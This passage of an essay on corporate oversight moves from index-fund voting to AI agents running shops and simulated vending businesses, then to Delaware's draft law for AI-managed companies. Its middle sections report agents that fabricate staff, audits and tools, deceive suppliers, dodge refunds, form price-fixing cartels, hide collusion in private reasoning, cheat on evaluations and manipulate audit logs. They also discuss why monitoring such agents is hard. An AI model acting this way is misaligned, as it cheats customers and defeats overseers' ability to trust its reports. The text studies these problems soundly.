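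Fisch (2020), in *The Uncertain Stewardship Potential of Index Funds*, attributes the low spending to the product. An index fund sells the market's return at a very low price. It needs no research to choose its shares, and it cannot charge extra for skill because rival funds tracking the same index earn almost the same return. She contrasts this with Trian Partners, a hedge fund that had invested $3.5 billion of its $12.7 billion in Procter & Gamble and spent an estimated $25 million contesting a board seat. Trian had a large stake in the result, specialist staff and high fees to pay for them. An index manager without these advantages might make a company worse by trying to second-guess its operations. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that index managers lack expertise because they choose not to hire experts.

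The cost to savers need not be large. If BlackRock increased its index team to 600 people at $300,000 each, it would spend $180 million a year, or about 20 cents for someone with $10,000 in its index funds. But BlackRock's rivals hold the same companies and could free-ride on the team's work, so BlackRock would pay the whole cost and win no customers from them.

Other scholars think the managers have enough reason to act. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the managers' stakes justify gathering information about particular companies, and that index managers are especially effective on governance questions that recur across many of them. A manager that has worked out how a board should handle cybersecurity can use the answer at thousands of companies. Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that competition also gives the managers reasons to watch companies, though they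 accept that index funds generally lack the expertise to suggest operational improvements. Bebchuk and Hirst think the managers mostly neglect these opportunities, since they seldom propose changes themselves, even on common problems.

Dorothy Lund goes further. According to Fisch, she argues that index funds should not vote in corporate elections because they cannot justify the cost of monitoring the companies. If they abstained, shareholders with more reason to study the companies would decide, but insiders would also gain power. A founder with 30% of the votes would control 37.5% of those cast if index funds with 20% stayed out. Lund's proposal would therefore work best where the remaining voters are informed investors, and worst at companies like Klabin, where one shareholder already dominates.

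### Whether stewardship is for show

Schwartz agrees that careful voting earns index managers almost nothing. He argues that the big managers do it because they fear new regulation, so they make a show of stewardship to look responsible and vote in ways that please whoever is in power. He points out that the voting staff usually work apart from the people who invest the money, whose knowledge would be useful if the aim were to raise the value of companies.

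His best evidence is that BlackRock supported 6% of environmental proposals from shareholders in 2020 and 64% in 2021, after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president. Later votes also fit the theory. With Trump back in office, BlackRock opposed all but one of 318 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2026. Morrison notes that Vanguard supported none of the 241 it considered at American companies in 2025.

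Politics may not explain the whole reversal, because the proposals themselves may have become worse. Other shareholders' median support for such proposals in the United States also fell, from 13% to 6.7% in two years, and BlackRock says that many of them lacked economic merit or were too prescriptive. The theory also applies better to a few hundred controversial votes than to the tens of thousands of director elections that no politician follows.

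Schwartz proposes making managers reflect the wishes of the people whose money they invest. BlackRock does a version of this by letting some clients choose among voting policies, including some written by advisory firms. By June 2026, clients with $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible index shares had done so. This gives savers more say, but a client who picks a policy from a list knows no more about Klabin than BlackRock does, and probably less.

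### Judging a company by its form

Voting guidelines are a form of oversight by constraint, applied to the board instead of the business. Every guideline replaces a hard question about a company with an easier one. A team of 60 cannot work out whether each of 12,000 companies is well run, but it can find out whether the chief executive's relatives set the chief executive's pay.

Voting without studying each company can work. In 2025 BlackRock judged that too few directors of Hanwha Ocean, a Korean shipbuilder, were independent, and voted against its co-president. The next year the company nominated two new independent directors, and BlackRock supported the whole board. At Sopra Steria, a French technology company, BlackRock opposed a director who had attended 58% of board meetings in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and who also ran another company. A shareholder can see that poor attendance weakens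 a director's oversight without knowing the company's business, but he kept his seat with about 57% of the vote.

A company can pass all these checks and still be in serious trouble. The three JPMorgan directors whom shareholders turned against in 2013 had careers outside the bank, so a test of independence would not have flagged them. Linking pay to results has a similar weakness, because the results may be wrong. A bonus for each extra dollar of reported profit would have rewarded GE Power's managers for lowering their cost estimates.

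There is little evidence that such rules improve performance. Fisch reports that researchers have not established a link between independent boards and company value, although investors demanded such boards for decades. Studies of staggered boards, whose members are elected in different years, have mixed results, and some find that these boards can raise a company's value. Investors also pushed companies to pay executives for performance, but stock options, an early favourite method, may have encouraged excessive risk-taking. Fisch uses this evidence to argue for caution, and the evidence runs only to 2020, but it covers several of the rules that index managers have relied on most.

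One explanation is that the same rule helps some companies and harms others. Suppose independent directors add 2% to the value of the half of companies whose business outsiders can follow, and take 2% from the other half. The average effect would be zero, and only someone who understood the companies could tell which ones benefited. Fisch cites research suggesting that companies should settle their governance one by one, but this would require knowledge that index managers lack.

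Another explanation is that the benefits are real but too small to detect. Suppose a study compares companies that follow a rule with an equal number that do not. If companies' annual returns typically vary by s percentage points and the rule adds m, the study needs roughly

(4s/m)²

annual results before the gap is unlikely to be luck. With an assumed s of 30, finding a gain of one point takes 14,400 results, or less than four years of data from 4,000 companies. Finding a gain of 0.1 points takes 1.44 million, or 360 years. Yet a gain of 0.1% on BlackRock's index shares would be worth $8.8 billion to its clients, and a loss of the same size would be just as hard to notice.

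General voting rules suit an index fund better than the owner of one company. A fund that holds everything benefits from a rule that is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and it can bear the harm the rule does at some companies, while someone with all their savings in one of those companies cannot. But the fund still has to know that the rule helps on average, and nobody has shown this for many such rules.

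### What a larger staff could see

Bebchuk and Hirst want index managers to hire financial experts to identify companies with severe or persistent problems and propose changes. This would probably help where the trouble is visible and nobody has bothered to act. An activist hedge fund may eventually step in, but typically only after a company has performed badly for about three years. An index manager with $1 billion at stake could raise the problem much sooner.

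Extra staff would help an index fund less at a company that specialists also misread. Herold's analysts knew energy trading well but still overvalued Enron, and GE needed outside actuaries to find most of the shortfall in its own insurance reserves.

Even a team of 600 would have only about 12 working days of staff time for each company where BlackRock votes, unless software could do much of the reading. The team could spend longer on the largest holdings, but these include the big banks that Paul Singer's analysts reportedly could not understand.

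Better staff could still recognise when they did not understand something. An analyst who knows enough about banking to see that nobody outside a bank can value its portfolio could ask the directors whether the portfolio has a size limit, who can change it, and whether they are told when a trader exceeds it. If the answers are poor, the fund can vote against the members of the risk committee. This takes more knowledge than counting independent directors but much less than valuing the portfolio, and the analyst could ask every bank in the index the same questions.

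## Shops run by AI agents: what the balance showed and what the records showed

An analyst can question a bank's directors because people made the bank's decisions, or at least approved them. In 2025 two firms, Anthropic and Andon Labs, began running shops in which software made most of the decisions. Anthropic develops Claude, a language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies and can also send emails or change prices if given the tools. Andon Labs is a startup that tests such models by putting them in charge of businesses. Both firms published the shops' financial results and extracts from what the agents wrote, so readers can compare what an owner would have learned from the bank balance with what the agent was doing.

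### A fridge in an office

Project Vend began in early 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, covers about the first month. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the office messaging system to answer its customers, who were Anthropic's staff. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

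The shop lost money. Anthropic showed the loss only in a chart, but Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge* put it at nearly 20% of the store's value. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. An owner who saw only the chart would have correctly concluded that Claudius was a bad shopkeeper.

From the balance alone, the owner would probably have blamed ordinary misjudgement, but the records show odder faults. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not work out exactly what caused this episode, and a monthly balance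 would not have shown it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the firm switched to newer models and let the agent see what it had paid for each item. The firm also opened machines in New York and London and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

Cash looked like a good appointment from the shop's results, and the number of discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived. But Cash approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than a hundred, so it presumably approved over 800. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic suspected that the business made money in spite of its chief executive, and gave more credit to a procedure that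 made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and missed many of the same problems. When a member of staff proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. People stopped both plans before any money moved, so neither would have appeared in the accounts.

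Some errors were easier to find. In one message Cash gave the quarter's sales target as $15,000, sales so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. An owner could find this error by simple subtraction, and could fairly wonder what other figures the chief executive had got wrong.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the same test in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. The balance was accurate but of no use as a warning.

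### A thousand dollars in the bank

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods in total, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

One agent announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck. Another paid $1,000 for $50,000 of store credit. When someone asked whether the shop could afford this, the agent reported to Andon Labs that it had about $1,001 in the bank, nearly all of it the second customer's money. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue.

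Judging by its bank balance, the shop was a small business with some cash in hand. By the agent's own figures, it was about $492,000 short of what it needed to keep its promises. The debt was partly imaginary, since the customers were mostly testers having fun and a court might not have enforced a promise to sell a truck for a dollar. Still, a bank balance doesn't show debts until they are paid, and the agent that made these promises also kept the list of them. The agent cancelled the orders after asking for guidance.

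Asking the agents how they worked was also unreliable. An Andon Labs employee asked one of them who made sure that prices were fair. It replied that a pricing and finance team did this, with at least two people reviewing every change and regular audits of the process. Asked for names, it gave four. No such team existed, and in its reasoning, which Andon Labs records separately from its messages, the agent noted that it had no real names and then chose some. The same model invented a monthly safety inspection, with a date, a finding of no fire hazards and a link to the document.

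These answers described the controls an outside monitor would hope to find, such as separate roles and a second reviewer, so someone voting by guidelines would have approved. Andon Labs thinks most of its agents' false statements were unintentional, though some looked more like deliberate deception, and it finds the two hard to tell apart.

The simple requirement that a person approve each purchase worked better. When someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, this requirement prevented the laptops from being bought. The person approving the order needed to know roughly what a laptop costs, but did not need to understand language models.

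### Scored on the final balance

Andon Labs also runs its tests in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the original benchmark paper, tested agents on running a simulated vending machine and found that their performance often got worse over long periods, although each task was easy. In the second version, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and trades for a simulated year. The instructions told agents to do whatever it took to maximise their final bank balance. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs scores agents on that balance, averaged over five runs, so it oversees them by results alone.

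Claude Opus 4.6, a more powerful Anthropic model than those in the office shops, finished with an average of $8,017.59, according to a summary on the site Claude World. It falsely told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, and got a 40% price cut. It also avoided paying refunds and listed this among its successes for the year, because it had saved "hundreds of dollars". In the Arena, a version where several agents run competing machines, it organised all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3.

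Honesty about refunds might have cost only hundreds of dollars out of $8,000, between a few per cent and a little over a tenth. An owner who would happily have given that up could not have learned from the balance that there was a choice to make.

Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in the summer of 2026, averaged $11,181.87 when trading alone, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The site also gives results for the Arena, where Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3:

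| Model | Result in the Arena | Price truces it broke |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Judged by money alone, Sol and Opus 5 look like similar managers. The count of broken price truces needs careful interpretation, since a truce cheats customers and breaking one helps them. An owner worried about the law should be more concerned that the agents made truces at all. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law and later proposed minimum prices anyway. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs.

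High profits are not a reliable sign of misconduct by an AI agent. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in the result, claimed that its GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate simulation, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports, yet it underperformed on the vending benchmark, according to Distill Intelligence. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also points to technical causes for the lower earnings, including how often the model had to compress its memory.

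Reading an agent's letters would not have been enough either. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while planning in its private reasoning to match its competitors' prices. Whether that amounts to collusion depends on whether each agent would punish the other for undercutting it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes this point about pricing agents in general. Two firms may charge the same high price with or without a cartel, so price records cannot settle the matter, and the paper tests the agents for punishment directly.

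These were simulations, and the instructions encouraged ruthlessness. A model that treats the exercise as a game may behave better with real customers. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish games from reality as people do. TechFeed notes that Opus 5 had been less deceptive than Anthropic's other recent models in the company's own tests, so how deceptive a model appears also depends on who designs the test.

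Other researchers have begun to look at more than the final figure. *AutoVend* (2026), another simulated vending business, is based on the observation that final outcomes do little to explain why agents succeed or fail. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had six agents run farms, roasters and shops in a coffee trade. They also tested whether agents under pressure to meet targets inflated their numbers, as people at GE Power had been tempted to do.

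### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

People who measure AI models face the same difficulty as the owner of a vending machine. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, or from about a day and a half of work to more than six and a half weeks, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated.

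Nobody can choose between these figures from the scores alone, because a task completed by cheating may earn the same mark as one completed honestly. Somebody has to examine the run and decide whether the method was acceptable. The size of JPMorgan's trading loss similarly depended on judgements about the traders' prices.

### A shop and a café with real customers

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna, built on Claude, in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles and board games. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026).

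After five months, just over $60,000 remained. The shop had made about $20,000 in sales, and the AI had cost about as much (etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026)). Sales averaged roughly $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article.

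The shop probably lost more than this balance shows, and an owner could work that out with the lease and simple arithmetic. If the budget fell by almost $40,000 while $20,000 came in, the shop spent about $60,000. Five months' rent is $37,500 and the AI bill was $20,000, which leaves about $2,500 for two people's wages, the stock and the fittings. Unless the landlord waived some rent, Andon Labs must have paid part of the costs from outside the shop's budget.

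The records explain some of the poor sales. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It ordered too many candles, left out price tags, and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, though the shop doesn't sell tea (Resident, *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules*, 2026). Other failures would not have affected sales. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The balance therefore reflects both Luna's decisions and those of the people correcting it, and an owner cannot separate the two from the total.

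Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. The title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presents it as a success, and Distill Intelligence puts sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor. Sales figures leave out waste, however. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the café had no stove, and later bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, so a customer may have learned more about how the café was run than someone reading the sales figure.

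Skyfall AI has a more ambitious plan to buy a company and install an AI chief executive. If it goes ahead, owners will at least have several years of accounts from the same business under human managers, which the shops lacked.

### How long the records would take to read

All these businesses were tiny, and people could still check what the agents had done, so they are poor evidence about a large AI-run firm, where that might be impossible. Even at this scale, Andon Labs judged it unsustainable to read everything its agents produced, including their reasoning and messages to each other. It checked almost every customer conversation by hand in 2025 and used other models to scan the rest.

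According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent running one simulated vending machine for a year produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 45 to 75 million words, enough to fill 90,000 to 150,000 pages. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours, or about two to three working years, to read it all. By comparison, the lawyers who investigated Enron's partnerships reviewed about 430,000 pages.

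The token figure may be too high. According to the same summary, the agent pays $100 per million tokens, which would come to $6,000 to $10,000 a run, about as much as some of the best models had left at the end. Petersson's slide at a 2026 conference, described by AI Engineer (2026), also lists only 2,000 turns a run. An owner who read only the messages would need 40 to 80 hours to get through 3,000 to 6,000 of them, if they averaged 200 words.

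At an assumed $30 an hour, reading the messages would cost $1,200 to $2,400, which a machine's earnings of $8,000 would cover. Reading everything would cost $90,000 to $150,000. Much of the extra cost comes from reading the agent's reasoning, where Fable 5 planned to match its rivals' prices after refusing in writing to join the cartel. Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI would require an AI manager to record its actions, but an owner would still have to pay someone to read the record.

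Owners could read a random sample instead. If a fraction p of the messages contain something objectionable, the chance that a reader of n messages finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 45 of 4,500 messages are bad, reading 100 at random gives about a 63% chance of finding at least one bad message. If only one message is bad, as with a single illegal contract, the chance is about 2%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated bad behavior than a rare disaster.

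The rare checks that Holmstrom recommended work only on an employee who will act to avoid a penalty. It is unclear whether AI agents respond to threats this way. When one of Andon Labs' agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to have a purchasing tool that did not exist, a founder warned it that he might replace its model or shut it down. The agent promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool did not exist.

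## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

When the AI agent Luna hired two shop workers, Andon Labs had to be their formal employer. In Delaware, lawyers and officials want to test a kind of company that an AI agent would legally manage. The agent would sign contracts, own property and go to court in the company's name. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are registered in Delaware, so the state's company law affects almost everyone who owns an American index fund.

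The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager.

### A test that has not begun

The draft grew out of a 2025 resolution of the state legislature. Delaware News (2025) described the resolution as a first step that would need legislation to take effect. The state's AI Commission, which advises the legislature, gave the work to a subcommittee led by Patrick Callahan, a technology entrepreneur. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

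Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. At the end of October the full commission still had questions about it, so it had not gone to the governor or the legislature (Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026)). Legislators return in January 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC.

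If the draft law passes, its test programme would open within six months and run for 30 months. Each company could test its agent for up to 24 months, so only those that joined in the first six months could use the full time. The law would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it. A committee of ten voting members would decide who may take part. Delaware's Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members, run the programme daily and set the minimum capital. Applicants could not appeal the committee's decisions to a court.

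Individuals could not apply, and an AIC could test its business only with other organisations. Suppose the ferry company is a Delaware corporation and wants an agent to buy fuel for it and for other ferry lines. The company would form an AIC, become its sole member and put in cash. The agent would then deal with fuel suppliers, after telling each one that it is part of a temporary test that the state does not endorse.

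### Where the owner must understand

The ferry company would first have to convince the committee that it had an "adequate understanding" of its innovation, and a good enough plan to test, monitor and end it without harming the businesses it dealt with. The draft defines an innovation as a novel use of an AI agent to do business. Under that definition, the company would have to understand what the agent will do with the fuel orders, but perhaps not how it will choose between suppliers.

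The draft does not define "adequate". The applicant is a company, which understands things only through its people, and no particular person has to pass the test. At GE, staff in an insurance subsidiary knew about the rollforward while the group's executives did not, and an applicant in the same position might well pass. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and it would examine the applicant's understanding only on entry.

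The member must also have an operating agreement, a contract that governs its relations with the AIC. The agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, and somebody has to know the agent fairly well to write an honest summary. But the member can retrain the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct, which gives the member a reason to keep it vague. For example, "a language model that buys fuel" would still be true after the model had been changed ten times. The draft does not expressly require anyone to tell the committee about such changes, though the committee could require it in its rules.

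Under a third provision, if the AIC has no manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. Suppose the ferry company shuts its agent down on a Friday, when the agent holds forty fuel contracts with different prices and delivery dates. On Monday, somebody at the ferry company has to decide which deliveries to accept and which suppliers to pay. An owner that had never followed the agent's work would do this badly, and would probably have to do it just after something had gone wrong. The ferry company also couldn't keep running the AIC itself, because a court may dissolve an AIC after 30 days without an agent. Even if its own staff turned out to be better buyers, it would have to close the AIC or hand the work back to software.

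The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Directors owe their companies these duties, but ordinary shareholders do not. Under the duty of care, American courts expect directors to gather the relevant information before deciding.

### Limits on purpose, records and the off switch

Other provisions provide oversight by limiting what an AIC may do. Every AIC must file a reasonably detailed public statement of its purpose. If the fuel agent began lending money to suppliers, the ferry company could see, without knowing anything about language models, that the agent had gone outside its purpose.

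Some breaches are harder to spot. An agent that buys fuel may sensibly agree prices months ahead. If it agrees to buy twice as much as the boats will burn, it is betting on the price of oil, much as JPMorgan's traders turned a hedge into a bet. The owner could notice this without following the agent's reasons, but it would have to think of comparing the amount of fuel contracted with the amount the boats use. The member can also amend the purpose by filing a new one, though the state may suspend an AIC that strays from its approved application.

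The agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The ferry company would have to keep all records from the test, including everything the agent took in or produced, for at least two years after the test ended. While it remains the member, it may inspect any record the AIC maintains without giving notice or a reason. A former member must ask ten days ahead and in good faith.

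This is a strong right, but the draft does not require the member to use it. Reading everything would be impractical for most owners, as Andon Labs found with its own agents. The signed record only has to cover what the agent did. The agent's reasons might appear elsewhere in its output, but a reader would have to look for them.

The applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent at the end of the test or when the state suspends it. Someone who understands nothing about the agent can still switch it off. The member needs more knowledge afterwards, because it must take over the business and either fulfil any continuing duties to the AIC's customers or find somebody else who will.

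The draft's definition of an AI agent may rule out Andon Labs' most useful control, a person's approval of each purchase. The definition covers only software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". An agent that needed approval for every purchase might not qualify, and the AIC would then have no lawful manager.

### Working the capital test

The provision that looks easiest to check is the requirement that an AIC be "adequately capitalized". It has five parts. The AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its cash, or securities that are almost as good as cash, must at least equal the minimum set by the Secretary of State. And its total assets must satisfy

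A > L + C + M,

where A is assets, L is ordinary liabilities, C is contingent liabilities and M is the minimum. A contingent liability is a debt that will exist only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit.

Suppose the fuel AIC has assets of $3.0 million, owes $1.2 million and has a minimum of $1.0 million. It needs more than $2.2 million, so it passes comfortably. Then a supplier sues it for $3 million. The draft has no rule for valuing such a claim. One natural method is to multiply the amount by the chance of losing, which gives these results:

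| Value of the claim | Assets must exceed | Result with $3.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | $2.20 million | Passes by $0.80 million |
| $0.75 million (25% chance of losing) | $2.95 million | Passes by $0.05 million |
| $0.90 million (30% chance) | $3.10 million | Fails by $0.10 million |
| $3.00 million (counted in full) | $5.20 million | Fails by $2.20 million |

The AIC could pass or fail depending on whether a lawyer puts its chance of losing the case at 25% or 30%. The subtraction is easy, but someone must first be able to value the claim. The Secretary of State needs similar knowledge to set the minimum, because an amount that suits an agent that buys fuel may be far too low for one that designs bridges.

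The cash requirement is easier to verify, because the owner can ask the bank. But cash alone is a poor safeguard. With a minimum of $1,000, Andon Labs' "happy hour" agent would have met the cash requirement but failed the total assets requirement because of the goods it had promised.

The agent may also do the valuation that supports a payment to the member. The AIC can rely on reasonable accounts or a fair valuation to decide that it is able to pay, and either the agent or the member may order the payment. JPMorgan had a similar overlap of roles, since the office that took the risks also developed the model that measured them.

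### What the owner is liable for not knowing

The draft's rules differ on whether ignorance protects a member from liability. If the AIC pays out more than the capital test allows, the member must return the excess only if it knew that the payment broke the rule. The member is liable for business outside the AIC's purpose if it knew or should have known about it. This second rule gives members a reason to look at the records, because a member with access to all of them would find it hard to argue that it could not have known. It also gives them a reason to define the AIC's purpose broadly.

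The capital rule applies regardless of what anyone knew. Someone harmed by the AIC may argue that it was merely the member's tool and that the member should pay. The draft blocks this argument only if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm was done. In the example, the ferry company could lose that protection because of a mistaken estimate of the lawsuit, even if everybody made it honestly.

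The member must also add capital whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty could undo much of the liability shield. If an accident left the AIC owing $50 million, more than its assets, the member would have to make up the difference. A court might read the duty more narrowly, since another provision states that the AIC's debts are not the member's. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that Ann Lipton, another writer on business law, has questioned whether an AIC would provide the intended protection.

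Most critics fear that the law would give too much protection from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He asked for documents by 9 November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats take control of Congress next year, so his inquiry may not last.

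Under the draft, courts would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. A supplier that sued the fuel AIC would therefore not have to prove what went on inside the software. These presumptions would not extend to the member.

### Shareholders one level up

The member may be a corporation with a million shareholders. Those shareholders would not themselves be members, so they would not have the member's duties to understand the agent, top up its capital and take over when it stopped. They would also not have the member's right to read its records.

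An index fund that owned the ferry company could learn from the public register that the company had an AIC and what the AIC was for. It could probably learn little else from the state. Records the company gave programme officials would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee may publish results during the tests, but it does not have to publish a report until they end. For anything else, the fund would depend on what the ferry company chose to disclose or had to under securities law.

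This arrangement makes the ferry company's board responsible for oversight. The board may be the best place for it, since directors can hire an engineer and require someone to read the logs. But the directors would then be the only people between the agent and the owners, and the fund, under its guidelines, would judge them by their independence and attendance at meetings.

The draft prohibits one AIC from being the member of another, but it does not expressly prohibit an AIC from owning an ordinary company that is the member of a second AIC. The committee could refuse such an application, and would have good reason to, given how much the Van Sweringen brothers controlled through their chain of holding companies.

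### The case for running the test

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, make the fullest argument for giving companies run by AI their own legal form. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, a firm that turns laws and regulations into software. They argue that nobody can effectively prohibit such companies, so the law should give them a form that courts can recognise. Anyone harmed by an agent could then sue a defined company with capital behind it. Without such a form, they expect the business to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

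Callahan told the subcommittee that Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, was already letting AI agents use stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong. By testing the new legal form on a few dozen supervised companies, Delaware could also learn how often agents stray from their purpose, before deciding whether to make the form permanent.

Critics reply that people can already use AI agents inside ordinary, human-run companies. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner, of the University of Georgia, saw no overall plan for dealing with harm such companies might do.

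The supporters also have interests in the outcome. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme, and Nay's firm leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The state collects more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from the companies registered there, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". At $1,000 each, 20,000 AICs would increase that income by 1%, so any significant gain would require expansion well beyond the test.

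### Managers who cannot go to prison

The critics' most important argument is that the punishments that deter people do not deter an AI agent. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), companies behave well partly because their people fear losing their jobs, reputations or freedom. People may also have a conscience, and professionals have rules to follow. An AI agent has no career to protect and cannot be imprisoned.

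Suppose the fuel AIC, with net assets of $1.8 million, could save $200,000 by using an unsafe storage tank. The tank has a one in a hundred chance of leaking and doing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so the saving is not worth the risk. But if the liability shield holds, the ferry company would lose only its $1.8 million in a leak, an expected loss of $18,000, so it would gain on average by using the tank.

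Owners of any limited company face this temptation. In an ordinary company, though, a human manager has to approve the tank, and she might refuse because a leak could end her career or put her in court. An AIC has no such manager. Frank Burns, a Democratic member of Delaware's House of Representatives, thinks the liability protection would encourage owners to use riskier AI models.

Fear of personal punishment is an imperfect safeguard. Fastow could foresee prison and still made his deals, and GE paid the SEC's penalty with its shareholders' money. The draft would preserve some of that fear, because Delaware's criminal law would still apply to the member, which people would run. But criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so a director who never looked at the agent's records would have less to fear from a prosecutor than one who read them and did nothing.

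Owners can change an AI agent in ways they cannot change an employee. They can retrain it, narrow its objectives, restrict the tools and data it can use, or have another AI system supervise it. In background material that WHYY obtained, Norm Ai's executives describe these methods and concede that the behaviour of agents in all situations "may not be fully predictable".

### Records written by the party they judge

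Most of the draft's rules depend on records, many of which the agent writes. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence, and points to reports of agents manipulating records and audit logs. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

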